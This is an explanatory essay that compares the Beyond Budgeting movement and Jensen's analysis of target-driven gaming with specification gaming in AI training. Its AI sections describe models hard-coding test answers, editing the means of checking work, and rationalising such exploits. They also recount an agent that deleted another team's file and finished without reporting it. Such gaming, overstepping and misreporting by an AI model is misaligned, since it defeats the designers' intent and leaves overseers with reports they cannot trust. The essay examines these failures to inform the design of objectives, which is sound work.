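# What the movement to abolish fixed performance targets suggests for AI objective design

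## What did the movement against fixed targets propose, and what is specification gaming?

Beyond Budgeting is both a management movement and its set of twelve principles for running organisations without annual budgets or the fixed targets they contain. It took shape in Britain in the late 1990s and drew heavily on Scandinavian companies. Its supporters hold that managers who must reach a set figure by a set date will find ways to reach it that don't benefit the organisation.

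Engineers who train AI systems face a similar problem, which they call specification gaming or reward hacking. A system that learns by maximising a score often finds ways to score well that its designers never intended. The movement proposed comparing people with their peers instead of judging them against a fixed number. Some AI training methods look much like this, because they judge a score only relative to other scores or to a level that moves. Whether managers' experience applies to trained systems depends on exactly how targets fail in each case.

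### From Handelsbanken to the Round Table

In 1970 Svenska Handelsbanken, Sweden's largest commercial bank, was in crisis. Profitability was low, the bank was in conflict with the authorities, and its executive director had left along with several top officials, as Jan Wallander recalled in *Budgeting* (1999). The board gave the director's job to Wallander, a former economist who had spent ten years at a provincial bank in the north. The bank stopped using budgets in the early 1970s, according to a summary of the movement's ideas on the Management And Accounting Web. Wallander said a budget was unnecessary at best and harmful at worst, a remark that the Agile Business Consortium's *Beyond Budgeting* (2023) repeats. Other Nordic firms did the same as Handelsbanken. IKEA, for example, scrapped conventional budgeting in 1992.

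The movement proper began with two Englishmen, Jeremy Hope and Robin Fraser, who had separately come to the same complaint about budgeting. Hope had worked in finance for several British companies. Fraser was a consulting partner at the accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand and had led a study which concluded that budgeting held many organisations back. *Institutional work between fidelity and dissemination* (Becker, Messner and Schäffer, 2015) traces how the two met at a conference in 1997 and founded the Beyond Budgeting Round Table, a network of member companies, at the start of 1998. Over the next three years they visited about fifteen companies, wrote up each one, and combined the practices they admired into a single model. They sought out firms that had already given up budgets, so the visits were a reasonable way to learn what such firms do but could not reliably show whether firms that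 kept their budgets fared worse.

The founders first criticized budgets for wasting time, not for encouraging gaming. Hope told The CFO's *Financial management* (1998) that budgets typically took three to six months to complete, drove everybody crazy and added little value. In a 2002 white paper, reprinted in part in *Update of the Beyond Budgeting Principles* (Bogsnes, Larsson and colleagues, 2016), the founders reported that senior managers at some Round Table meetings had admitted to dubious practices under pressure to meet year-end targets. Those admissions, together with press criticism of "managing the numbers" after Enron collapsed, led the founders to put much more weight on the fixed target as a cause of bad conduct. In 2004 they listed eliminating gaming as one of six reasons to adopt their model.

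### One figure, three jobs

The movement wanted to abolish the fixed performance contract, in which a manager agrees to reach a set figure by a set date and receives a reward or penalty depending on the result. *Target setting* (Hope, 2009), a paper published by the software vendor IBM, describes how such contracts multiply. Senior executives promise investors or bankers a level of earnings. They then divide that promise among the divisions, whose managers each commit to a budget, usually for twelve months. Managers bargain for a lower figure than executives want, and Hope thought the compromise usually fell far short of what the business could do. Once the year starts, a bonus threshold or the fear of a harder target next year can distort behaviour further.

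The movement attributed much of the trouble to using one number, the annual budget figure, as a target for the manager, a forecast of what would happen and an allocation of money. These uses can require different figures. Suppose a sales division will most likely sell 100 units next year. A good target might be 115, because a target should stretch people. The forecast should be 100, because the factory and the treasury will plan around it. The division's funding is a separate decision, since some of the projects worth funding will only turn up in June. If the company writes 115 into the budget, the factory makes stock that will probably go unsold. If it writes 100, the target no longer stretches anyone. And if the manager's bonus depends on the figure, she has a reason to say 90, which misleads everyone who relies on her estimate.

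Bjarte Bogsnes and colleagues therefore call for a separate process for each purpose. Targets should be ambitious and give direction more than precision, and teams should preferably set their own. Forecasts should give the most likely outcome and take little enough work that a company can revise them often. Companies should release money as needs arise, not in a detailed yearly grant. Bogsnes, who chairs the Round Table, observes that many organisations treat a budget as a minimum as well as a maximum, because departments lose the money they don't spend.

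The rolling forecast, probably the best-known tool associated with the movement, is a regularly updated estimate of what will happen. Nobody earns a reward for hitting it, so it is not a target, although it is easy to mistake for one. A company that revises its figures every quarter and then pays bonuses on the revised figures still has a fixed performance contract, but with a shorter term. The twelve principles do not prescribe rolling forecasts, as Becker and colleagues point out, although people commonly treat them as part of the approach. The principles do require forecasting to be unbiased, and Hope expected more honest forecasts once companies had separated them from goals and rewards.

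Hope proposed replacing the fixed target with a "relative improvement contract", in which executives provide a challenging and open setting and teams agree to keep improving against their peers without committing to a number in advance. At Handelsbanken, branch teams regularly compared their results with other branches' and reset their own goals if they thought it necessary. *The dawning of a new age* (Leitch, 2003), by a consultant sympathetic to the movement, gives the main technical argument for this approach. Evaluators judge performance in hindsight against competitors inside and outside the company, so when business conditions unexpectedly improve, everyone's results rise and the benchmark adjusts automatically.

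If a branch's profit is *a* + *c*, where *a* is the branch's own contribution and *c* is the effect of the economy, the same for every branch, then the average profit across branches is the average contribution plus *c*. Subtracting that average from the branch's profit cancels *c* and leaves the difference between the branch's contribution and the average contribution. Managers who set a fixed target in January have to guess *c*.

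Hope's own examples do not fully follow his principle, because they include fixed numbers. Handelsbanken's managers knew that the benchmark cost-to-income ratio was 40 per cent, and the manufacturer Tomkins expected its units to come near 10 per cent sales growth, 10 per cent return on sales and 10 per cent return on capital. But no one renegotiated these numbers each year, as they would a budget, and Hope describes them as broad expectations rather than commitments.

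### A change of standard that came with much else

Relative evaluation was only one part of the model. In the 2016 version, six of the twelve principles concern leadership: a shared purpose, values in place of detailed rules, open information, accountable teams, autonomy and attention to customers. The other six concern management processes: the rhythm of planning, targets, forecasts, resource allocation, performance evaluation and rewards. Hope and Fraser argued in their 2003 book that a company could adopt the adaptive processes without fully decentralising, but could not fully decentralise without them. In later papers, the Round Table was stricter and insisted that companies could not pick and choose among the principles.

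Two of the process principles are important for any comparison with AI. The rewards principle ties variable pay to shared success against the competition. Bogsnes and colleagues recommend avoiding individual bonuses, which they think suit only simple tasks with easily measured output where quantity counts for more than quality. Under the evaluation principle, managers should take off their "measurement-glasses" when they assess someone, and consider parts of the work that no one measures or could measure. A company that follows all the principles changes the standard, lowers the personal stake in the score, lets human judgement override the measure, and moves decisions to people closer to the customer. If gaming then falls, any of these changes might be the reason.

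Not every adopter took up the whole model. Becker and his co-authors summarised 25 interviews and fourteen years of attending the movement's meetings in Strategic Finance's *the evolution of an accounting innovation*. Consultants toned the idea down because they earned money from conventional budgeting projects. The publisher of the 2003 book moved the process principles to the front to suit readers in finance. The Round Table itself gradually began to present the model as a journey that a firm could start by improving its existing budget. A later interview with Becker takes its title from his conclusion, *Many of the original Beyond Budgeting suggestions have become mainstream* (2025). A firm counted as an adopter may therefore have abolished fixed targets or only added a rolling forecast to them.

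### Policies, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system chooses its actions using a rule called the policy. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and an action is a piece of text or a command to a computer. After each attempt, the training program computes a number, called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make whichever actions earned high rewards more likely.

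Designers can seldom write down what they want as a formula. They settle for a proxy reward, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that stands in for what they want. For a piece of software, the proxy may be the share of automated tests that it passes. For an essay or a piece of advice there is no such test, so developers commonly train on human preferences, in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
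2. A second model, called the reward model, learns from a large number of these choices to give any answer a score.
3. The developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly.

In the second step the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

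Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer with a much higher score than the other is almost certain to be preferred. In some versions, another AI system makes the comparisons instead of people. In either case, the reward in the third step is a prediction of approval, and it can be wrong about answers unlike those in the original comparisons.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy reward in ways the designers did not intend. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, defines reward hacking in almost the same way, as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. For example, an agent might be asked to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, with its reward being the share of five tests the program passes. The agent writes a program that recognises the five test lists and prints stored answers. The program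 passes every test but cannot sort any other list. It earns the same reward as one that can sort any list, so training reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

This failure is common. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, illustrates reward hacking for lay readers with two examples, hard-coding the answer and editing the means by which someone checks the work. *EvilGenie* reports explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. The American standards agency NIST describes the problem as a long-familiar one that requires developers to design training tasks carefully so that models do not converge on unintended solutions.

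### How often current models cheat

The problem has outlasted several generations of models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The widest comparison across companies is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker's front page with others from a Chinese news report on the same results, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

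| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent was told to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files used by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The article gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. The much larger gap between 1% and 60% suggests that a developer's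 choices can greatly reduce cheating.

Low exploit rates may not hold on harder tasks. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on difficult variants, where an honest solution was harder to find. In 72% of reward hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. Simple repairs to the test environment cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

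Those repairs acted on the measure, the quantity that the evaluator scores, such as profit or the share of tests passed. Beyond Budgeting mostly acted on the standard, the level of the measure that counts as good. The difference matters because people and trained systems can game an objective in more than one way. A bonus threshold makes the unit of sales that reaches it worth far more than the next, which is a fault in the shape of the reward. A manager who talks her target down has influenced the standard. The program with five stored answers exploits a flaw in the measure, whether the pass mark is 80 per cent, 100 per cent or the average score of rival programs. Likewise, a bank branch that books profit on loans its customers will never repay rises in a league table of branches, just as it would have met a budget. Does changing the standard help when the measure is flawed?

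## How do fixed targets produce gaming?

The founders of Beyond Budgeting wanted to abolish the annual target. Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, thought companies could keep it for planning as long as nobody's pay or promotion depended on it. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), he traced most gaming to the shape of the line that relates a manager's pay to her performance.

### The hurdle and the cap

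In the scheme Jensen considered typical, a manager earns a flat salary until her results reach a hurdle, commonly 80% of the target. At the hurdle she receives a bonus, often a large one, which grows with performance up to a cap, commonly 120% of the target. The hurdle and the cap are kinks, points at which the reward for one more unit of performance changes abruptly.

The amounts in this example are invented, and Jensen's argument does not depend on them. Suppose a manager's bonus is $40,000 at 80% of target and rises by $1,000 for each further percentage point, to $80,000 at 120%. She expects to reach exactly 100% next year, which will earn her $60,000. She can move profit between this year and next by shipping orders early or late, or by choosing when to recognise an expense.

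| True result this year | What she does | Reported results, this year and next | Gain in total bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Moves 15 points into next year | 45% and 115% | $15,000 |
| 78% | Takes 2 points from next year | 80% and 98% | $38,000 |
| 100% | Moves 5 points into next year | 95% and 105% | None |
| 130% | Moves 10 points into next year | 120% and 110% | $10,000 |

The manager at 78% has the most to gain. Jensen thought the company would probably lose little if she only moved profit from one year to another. But even if gaining those 2 points cost the company 20 points of profit next year, she would collect $40,000 in each year and still be $20,000 ahead. Jensen describes managers at a heavy-equipment manufacturer who earned their bonuses by shipping unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time. They then finished assembling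 the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at great cost, which lowered the company's profit.

At 60% the incentive reverses. The manager has already lost this year's bonus, so she does better by making a bad year worse and starting the next one with a reserve. Accountants call this taking a big bath. Jensen watched the top managers of a durable-goods company try both tactics within a few months. In September they announced that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order before the year ended. By November they could see they would miss the bonus anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. A real slump could also have produced a record loss, so the episode is consistent with Jensen's account but doesn't prove it.

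A manager near the cap also wants to save profit for later. Jensen cites the supermarket company Kroger, which found that some executives at its Ralphs chain hid income in various accounts during quarters when results beat the budget.

Between the hurdle and the cap, where the bonus rises in a straight line with profit, a manager gains nothing by shifting profit from one year to another, because whatever she adds to one year's bonus she loses from the other's. Jensen based his remedy on this.

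### Bonuses that accelerate

Managers who accepted Jensen's case against bonus caps often wanted to replace them with a bonus that grows faster as results improve. In his example, a manager who meets the budget exactly earns $12,000 a year, or $24,000 over two years. If she arranges to reach 80% of budget one year and 120% the next, she earns $10,000 and then $20,000, a total of $30,000 for the same average performance. She would therefore accept some loss of real performance to make her results fluctuate.

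The general rule is a piece of mathematics called Jensen's inequality, after an unrelated Danish mathematician. If *f* is a convex function, meaning that its graph bends upwards, then for any result *x* and any swing *s*:

[*f*(*x* − *s*) + *f*(*x* + *s*)] / 2 ≥ *f*(*x*)

When the bonus line bends downwards, the inequality reverses and managers gain by smoothing their results, like the manager at 130% in the table.

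In January 2001, Chrysler introduced an incentive scheme for its dealers based on monthly sales targets. Dealers who sold up to 75% of their target received nothing. Above that, Chrysler paid $150 a car up to 99% of target, $250 from 100%, and $500 beyond 110%. If each rate applied to every car sold that month, a dealer with a target of 100 cars would earn $50,000 by selling 100 in each of two months, and $72,000 by selling 80 and then 120. In April, Chrysler's sales fell by 18% while the industry's fell by about 10%. Its chief executive said that dealers worried about missing their targets had ordered fewer vehicles. Jensen suspected that they had also put off sales until May, though he had no dealer records to show it.

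Better evidence comes from the sales records of a large software vendor that paid accelerating commissions. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them financially. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. The salespeople didn't have to falsify anything, since the customers and contracts were real.

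### Bargaining over the target

Besides adjusting her results, the manager can try to get the target lowered. If her bonus depends on the gap between her results and the target, persuading her superiors to lower the target by one point earns her as much as raising her results by one point, and usually takes less effort. Her superiors know this, so they exaggerate what she can achieve. Jensen concluded that neither side has a reason to estimate this accurately.

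At a large beverage company, a regional vice president of sales underestimated one quarter's demand so that he could easily exceed his forecast. The operations staff relied on the forecast, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. Another company spent from May to November each year negotiating its budget. Over five years, the only planned figure it achieved was net income, on which its bonuses depended. Revenues and expenses were always at least 10% off, and managers usually made up the difference by cutting research and investment.

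Tougher targets do not solve this problem. Jensen describes a new chief executive who thought his managers set their goals too low and demanded ambitious ones, but left the kink in their pay at the budget figure. The managers spent much of the first year lobbying for easier targets. Once they saw that they would miss the targets, they gave up on the year and waited for lower ones. They hid the shortfall from the chief executive until the last minute, and the board dismissed him.

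Jensen's remedy was to make pay a straight line:

pay = salary + *b* × performance

Here *b* is the bonus for each unit of performance. The target does not appear in the formula, so a manager gains nothing by negotiating a lower one. The gain from moving profit between years also disappears, apart from a little interest, because moving a unit from next year to this year raises this year's bonus by *b* and lowers next year's by the same amount. The company can still write a budget, and managers might even give it honest figures.

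Jensen did not think it would be easy to remove kinks from pay. Companies set a minimum because employees have mortgages, and a maximum because executives dislike seeing a subordinate earn more than they do. Both limits create kinks, but he thought they would do little harm if they lay well outside the range of likely results. He also warned that promoting only managers who beat their budgets can bring the target back, even when their bonuses have no kinks.

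### The ratchet effect

A company that wants to avoid negotiating a target might set it at last year's result, which managers cannot dispute. Any improvement then raises the next year's target, so managers have a strong reason not to improve. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a manager earns a bonus of *b* for each unit of output above last year's output:

bonus this year = *b* × (output this year − output last year)

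Let *d* be the value to her today of one dollar next year. If she produces one more unit today, this year's bonus rises by *b*. Next year's standard also rises by one unit, which lowers next year's bonus by *b*, a loss worth *db* to her today. The extra unit is therefore worth:

*b* − *db* = *b*(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.9, she keeps only a tenth of the incentive the company thinks it is offering, so she responds to a nominal bonus of $100 a unit as if it were $10.

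The calculation above assumes the extra unit is produced in only one year. Jensen considers a lasting improvement that takes effort to maintain, and the answer is the same. A permanent rise of one unit earns the manager *b* once, in the first year. After that, her standard is one unit higher too, so she earns nothing more for it. If the effort costs her *c* every year, the total cost in today's money is *c*/(1 − *d*), so the improvement is worth making only when *c* is less than *b*(1 − *d*). A manager in her last year before retirement faces no such penalty, because someone else will inherit the higher standard.

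Making the standard rise more slowly helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose that each year it closes only a fraction *k* of the gap between itself and the latest output. An extra unit today then raises the standard by *k* next year, by *k*(1 − *k*) the year after, and by less each year from then on. Subtracting the present value of all those losses leaves her with this share of the nominal incentive:

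(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + *dk*)

When *k* is 1, this is the earlier result. When *k* is a quarter and *d* is 0.9, she keeps about 31%.

Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that economists first met the problem in Soviet planning. Planners raised a factory's target whenever the factory met or exceeded it, so managers had a reason to hold back. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modelled an enterprise that weighs higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later.

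A company can create a ratchet without writing one into its rules. If workers believe that management will cut the rate of pay after a year of high bonuses, they will guess how much output would trigger a cut and produce less than that. Jensen's main example is a study by Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year in the mid-twentieth century and secretly recorded how he and the other lathe operators limited their output. Roy estimated that ending the practice would raise productivity by between 33% and 150%. Jensen expected gains of roughly 50% to 100% wherever such schemes exist, but one shop is weak evidence for such a general claim.

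More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on the setting. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory when workers and firms had no alternative partners, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effects. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) analysed nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Companies did raise targets after a good year, but managers who had done well found their next target easier. The researchers therefore rejected the ratchet effect for senior managers. Apparently these companies raised their targets by less than the managers' own prospects had improved. The pattern was stronger at companies that could make credible long-term commitments, which supports Jensen's advice to set bonus lines several years ahead. The formula *b*(1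 − *d*) best describes a company that uses everything it learns from a good year against the person who produced it.

### Lying to reach a goal that pays nothing

Jensen's straight-line pay schedule removes the financial reason to reach a particular number. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether people need a financial reason to cheat when they have a goal. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of participants in a pilot study had reached, but got no reward for meeting it. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

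The students then checked their own words against a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine or more in each round. Those with a paid goal took their earnings from an envelope of dollar bills. Everyone put the workbook and the report into separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But in the final round each student received a unique set of letters, which let the experimenters match each report to its workbook without learning who the student was.

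| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Rounds with eight words reported as nine or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Unpaid goal | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Paid goal | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

Students with goals lied mostly when they had come close to meeting them. Those who overstated their results in some rounds and honestly reported missing the goal in others had made an average of 7.5 words in the overstated rounds and 5.0 in the honest ones. Carelessness doesn't explain the overstatements, because careless students would have understated their results about as often, and students in the two groups with goals did not. Only one of these students took money for a round in which he or she admitted missing the goal, and it was a single dollar, so they weren't simply taking whatever they could.

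The difference between the paid and unpaid groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that money made the lying worse. The evidence that an unpaid goal increases lying is also fairly weak. The share of students who lied at least once was only just significantly higher in the unpaid group than in the do-your-best group, and that was on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided test. The results for rounds with eight words look stronger, but one student could contribute several of those rounds.

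A later study of real sales teams, *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021), supports the idea that people care about reaching a number for its own sake. The teams earned a higher commission rate once their daily sales passed certain levels. Their sales bunched at these levels, although standard economic models predict that workers will avoid stopping there because the next sale earns them more. Kuhn and Yu concluded that the teams had adopted the levels as shared goals and took satisfaction in reaching them. This was honest effort, not gaming, but it suggests that people can still care about reaching a target after a company removes the change in pay attached to it.

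Cadsby, Song and Tapon tested Jensen's remedy directly in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, using a similar word game. Some students earned $3.60 for each round in which they reported at least nine words. Others earned 40 cents for every word they reported. For a student who has made eight words, inventing one more is worth $3.60 under the target and 40 cents under per-word pay. A student who has made nine words gains nothing by lying under the target, but can always earn another 40 cents by lying under per-word pay. We cannot predict from theory alone which scheme produces more cheating, because that depends on how quickly people's guilt grows with the size of the lie.

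In this experiment, cheating was more common with a target. Another student marked each workbook first, and the researchers counted it as active cheating when the owner overruled a correct mark to raise the total. Of the students with a target, 46% did so at least once, compared with 25% of those on the straight-line scheme. The two groups made about the same number of real words. However, each scheme ran in only one session, so something particular to one session could account for part of the gap. The largest single cheat was also on the straight-line scheme, where one student claimed 38 words too many, almost half of all the false words in that group of 52.

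### Three ways to game an objective

That student illustrates a limit of straight-line pay that Jensen had already conceded. When pay rises steadily with reported performance, people have no special reason to reach 80% or 100% of a target, but they still earn more by reporting more, whether or not the report is true. The only remedies Jensen saw were controls that keep the measure accurate and heavy penalties for people caught falsifying it.

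The other limit applies when a company wants its bonus line to shift over the years, as it reasonably may if its market grows. Jensen thought this safe if the company fixes the formula at the outset and the shifts do not depend on what the manager does, now or later. If they do depend on her actions, the ratchet effect returns. He admitted that no method is perfect, since a formula fixed years ahead cannot account for how competition or the market develops.

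Both limits follow from writing the reward as a function of a measure and a standard:

reward = *f*(*m* − *s*)

Here *m* is the measured performance, *s* is the standard, and *f* is the rule that turns the difference between them into pay. Gaming can enter through any of these parts:

- **The shape of the reward.** If *f* has a kink or a curve, people gain by moving results around it. Straightening *f* removes the financial gain, though perhaps not the satisfaction of reaching a round number.
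- **Influence over the standard.** If the performer can affect *s*, she gains by keeping it low, whether by argument or by holding back output. Taking *s* out of her control solves this.
- **A flaw in the measure.** If *m* can rise without any improvement in what the organisation wants, people gain by raising *m* in that way. Only a better measure, or someone who checks what lies behind the number, will help.

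A manager can exploit a flawed measure without lying. Jensen disliked ratios for this reason. Suppose a company's capital costs it 10% a year. A $1,000 project that returns 40% earns $300 more than its capital costs, while a $10,000 project that returns 20% earns $1,000 more. The company should take both and gain $1,300. But together they return only about 22% on the money invested, so a manager judged on percentage return will take the small project and refuse the large one. Every figure she reports is accurate. Similarly, the program with five stored answers does pass its tests.

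Now suppose that a company has done everything Jensen asked of it. The rule is a straight line with slope *b*, and the standard is out of the performer's reach. The reward becomes:

*b* × (*m* − *s*) = *bm* − *bs*

The performer cannot change the term *bs*, so one more unit of *m* is worth *b* to her, whatever the standard is and however she obtains the unit. Replacing a budget with her peers' results changes how much she earns, but not what she gains from a false sale. On this reasoning, a new standard can stop people from bargaining over it or sandbagging, but cannot by itself fix a bad measure. Only experiments can show whether people still behave differently when their rivals set the standard. Some learning systems can also influence the standard or the reward in ways that an employee cannot.

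One company can have several of these faults at once. Managers at the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech-software company, earned large bonuses for meeting quarterly sales targets. In one quarter of 2000, they booked 90% of the unit's revenue in 30 deals signed during the last nine days. Jensen also cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers investigation, which found that fictitious sales made up about 70% of the nearly $160 million in sales that the unit reported between September 1999 and June 2000. The managers had routed bank loans through third parties to make it look as if customers had paid. A straight-line bonus would have removed the reason to rush deals through before the quarter closed, but managers would still have earned just as much from invented sales.

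## Did organisations that dropped fixed targets see less gaming?

Supporters of Beyond Budgeting report less gaming once a company drops its fixed targets. Most of their evidence comes from companies they admired, advised or worked for. Independent researchers have studied why companies abandon budgets and why some return to them, but have rarely measured gaming. A comparison of 201 organisations found only weak links between gaming and combinations of management practices.

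### The movement's own examples

Hope and Fraser expected gaming to fall because managers would plan with forecasts, which nobody has to hit. *Moving beyond Beyond Budgeting* (2024), a study of a Scandinavian bank, calls their criticism of budgets anecdotal. That seems fair, since they relied on visits to companies that had already given up budgets, where managers who still padded their figures were unlikely to mention it.

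Handelsbanken has the longest record of working without fixed targets. The bank reports in its *2025 Annual Report* that it still has no budgets, volume requirements or centrally determined sales targets. Its goal is to be more profitable than the average of its peers in its home markets, and by its own assessment it was meeting that goal at the end of September 2025. Branch staff who deal with customers receive no bonuses or commissions. The bank has a profit-sharing scheme called Oktogonen, but the SEK 142 million it set aside for 2025 was only about 1% of its staff costs.

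Handelsbanken's credit losses offer indirect evidence about gaming. A branch could look profitable by lending to customers who were unlikely to repay, because the interest arrives immediately and the losses come later. Since 2016, the bank's credit losses have averaged 0.03% of lending, against 0.09% at the other major Nordic banks. If its branches had been making bad loans to rise in the internal rankings, the losses should have appeared within those ten years. But Handelsbanken also has a policy of avoiding risky lending, which could explain the low losses by itself.

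The other well-known example is Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now named Equinor, where Bogsnes led the change. *Budgeting changes and success* (Kihn, 2023) notes that he described the company's principles in a 2013 paper. Bogsnes knew the reform better than an outsider could, but he was also one of its chief promoters.

### What Equinor rewards now

Equinor still uses fixed numbers to help set its top executives' bonuses. The table shows five of the company-wide measures from its *2025 Remuneration report*.

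| Measure | 2025 target | 2025 result | 2026 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incident frequency | Better than 0.3 | 0.21 | Better than 0.28 |
| CO₂ per barrel of oil equivalent produced | 6.8 kg or better | 6.3 kg | 6.3 kg or better |
| Production cost per barrel of oil equivalent | Below $6.4 | $6.6 | Below $5.9 |
| Return on capital, ranked among 12 companies | Top quarter | 2nd | Top quarter |
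| Shareholder return, ranked among 12 companies | Better than average | 9th | Better than average |

The 2026 emissions target equals the 2025 result, which is how a ratchet begins. These targets are for executive pay, so they don't show whether Equinor's divisions have gone back to budgets. But they do show that the company has not replaced every fixed target with a comparison against its peers.

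The peer comparisons also have thresholds where a small change in rank can make pay jump. Equinor multiplies each executive's bonus by a figure between 50% and 150%, depending on which quarter of the peer group the company falls in for return on capital and for shareholder return. In 2025 the multiplier was 117%. If Equinor had come tenth on shareholder return instead of ninth, it would have fallen into the bottom quarter, the multiplier would have been 100%, and the chief executive's bonus would have been about $42,000 lower.

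Human judgement makes some of the fixed targets less strict. Two executives were supposed to keep the break-even price of their project portfolios below $40 a barrel, and both came in at $41. The chief executive raised their scores partly because they came so close. A manager who expects this leniency has less reason to manipulate the figure to meet the target, but more reason to lobby whoever does the scoring.

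The bonuses are also modest, at most 25% of base salary. Equinor adopted this limit to meet the expectations of the Norwegian state, which owns 67% of the company. Its chief executive's annual bonus was 45% of salary for 2021 and 21% for 2024, when the new pay policy took effect. If Equinor's executives game less than they did in 2021, the limit may be a bigger reason than Beyond Budgeting.

### Companies that went back

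In their 2003 book, Hope and Fraser could not recall any organisation that wanted to return to budgeting. Sebastian Becker, who later helped to write the movement's history, studied four companies that had abandoned budgets and found that two had brought them back (*When Organisations Deinstitutionalise Control Practices*, 2014).

One was a bank that had followed the movement's advice closely. It switched off its budgeting software overnight and replaced annual plans and fixed targets with quarterly rolling forecasts and rewards based on internal league tables. When the economic crisis came, its managers saw fixed targets and central direction as a way to regain control. The other was a petrochemical company that hired a new chief executive, finance chief and head of human resources from outside. Becker explained in an interview for Global Network for Advanced Management's *How to Abandon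 Budgets for the Good of the Company* that they were used to budgets. A drug retailer and a maker of heating equipment carried on without budgets.

Becker attributed the reversals to new leaders and hard times, not to gaming, so they aren't evidence that gaming had continued without budgets. They do suggest that companies find it hard to do without fixed targets in a downturn, which is when managers are most likely to miss their targets and so to want to disguise their results. A company that restores targets in a downturn never finds out how its managers would have behaved under that pressure without them.

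The Scandinavian bank in *Moving beyond Beyond Budgeting* gave up its budget almost by accident. It was rebuilding its data systems and had no reliable accounts from which to prepare a budget for 2017. Its accounting department, which had been interested in Beyond Budgeting for some time, proposed doing without a budget. The bank deleted the word "budget" from its written policies in June 2016 and restored it about a year later, when the new systems were finished.

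In 2016 the bank replaced its budget with a forecast and, unusually, changed little else. It had already ended its monetary and share-based incentive schemes after the financial crisis, and it already left many decisions to its branches and compared the branches with one another. However, the researchers did not measure gaming. They interviewed 25 people about how the bank planned and controlled its business, and most of the interviewees were recalling events from several years earlier. One of the researchers also sits on the bank's board, though that researcher took no part in the interviews and did not see the transcripts.

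In practice, the forecast took over much of the budget's role. It covered the financial year and its horizon shrank from twelve months to three, so it was not a rolling forecast. Directors still compared it with actual results and asked about the differences. The former head of accounting used the language of the old system to explain why the forecast was needed: "we need to have numbers, we need to have a contract".

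After 2017 the bank kept a fixed budget for costs, which its managers could largely control, but used quarterly forecasts for revenue, which depended heavily on interest rates and the economy. The forecasts came mainly from a statistical model, whereas branches had negotiated the old budget figures with head office. The researchers concluded that the model reduced the bias that negotiation usually brings. This is the study's most useful finding about gaming, because managers have less influence over a standard set by a model than over one they negotiate. They still have some influence, since executives added their own judgement to the projections.

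Other attempts to drop budgets also ended in compromise. According to the same study, a multinational bank that had dropped its budgets began to use operational plans and fixed cost targets. Kihn describes research on a large multinational corporation where only one of three business units followed the new principles as head office intended. One of the other two restored its traditional budget.

### Adopters that kept their budgets

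Sandalgaard and Bukh (2014), in *Beyond Budgeting and Change*, studied a global agricultural and food cooperative that had drawn on the movement's ideas. They proposed that many such organisations would keep fixed budget targets. The cooperative lacked internal units it could sensibly compare, and it had to deliver the results its owners expected. Handelsbanken can compare its branches because it has hundreds of them doing similar work. A company with one refinery, one shipping line and one chain of shops can't rank them against each other so easily. It could compare itself with competitors instead, but only if they publish their results.

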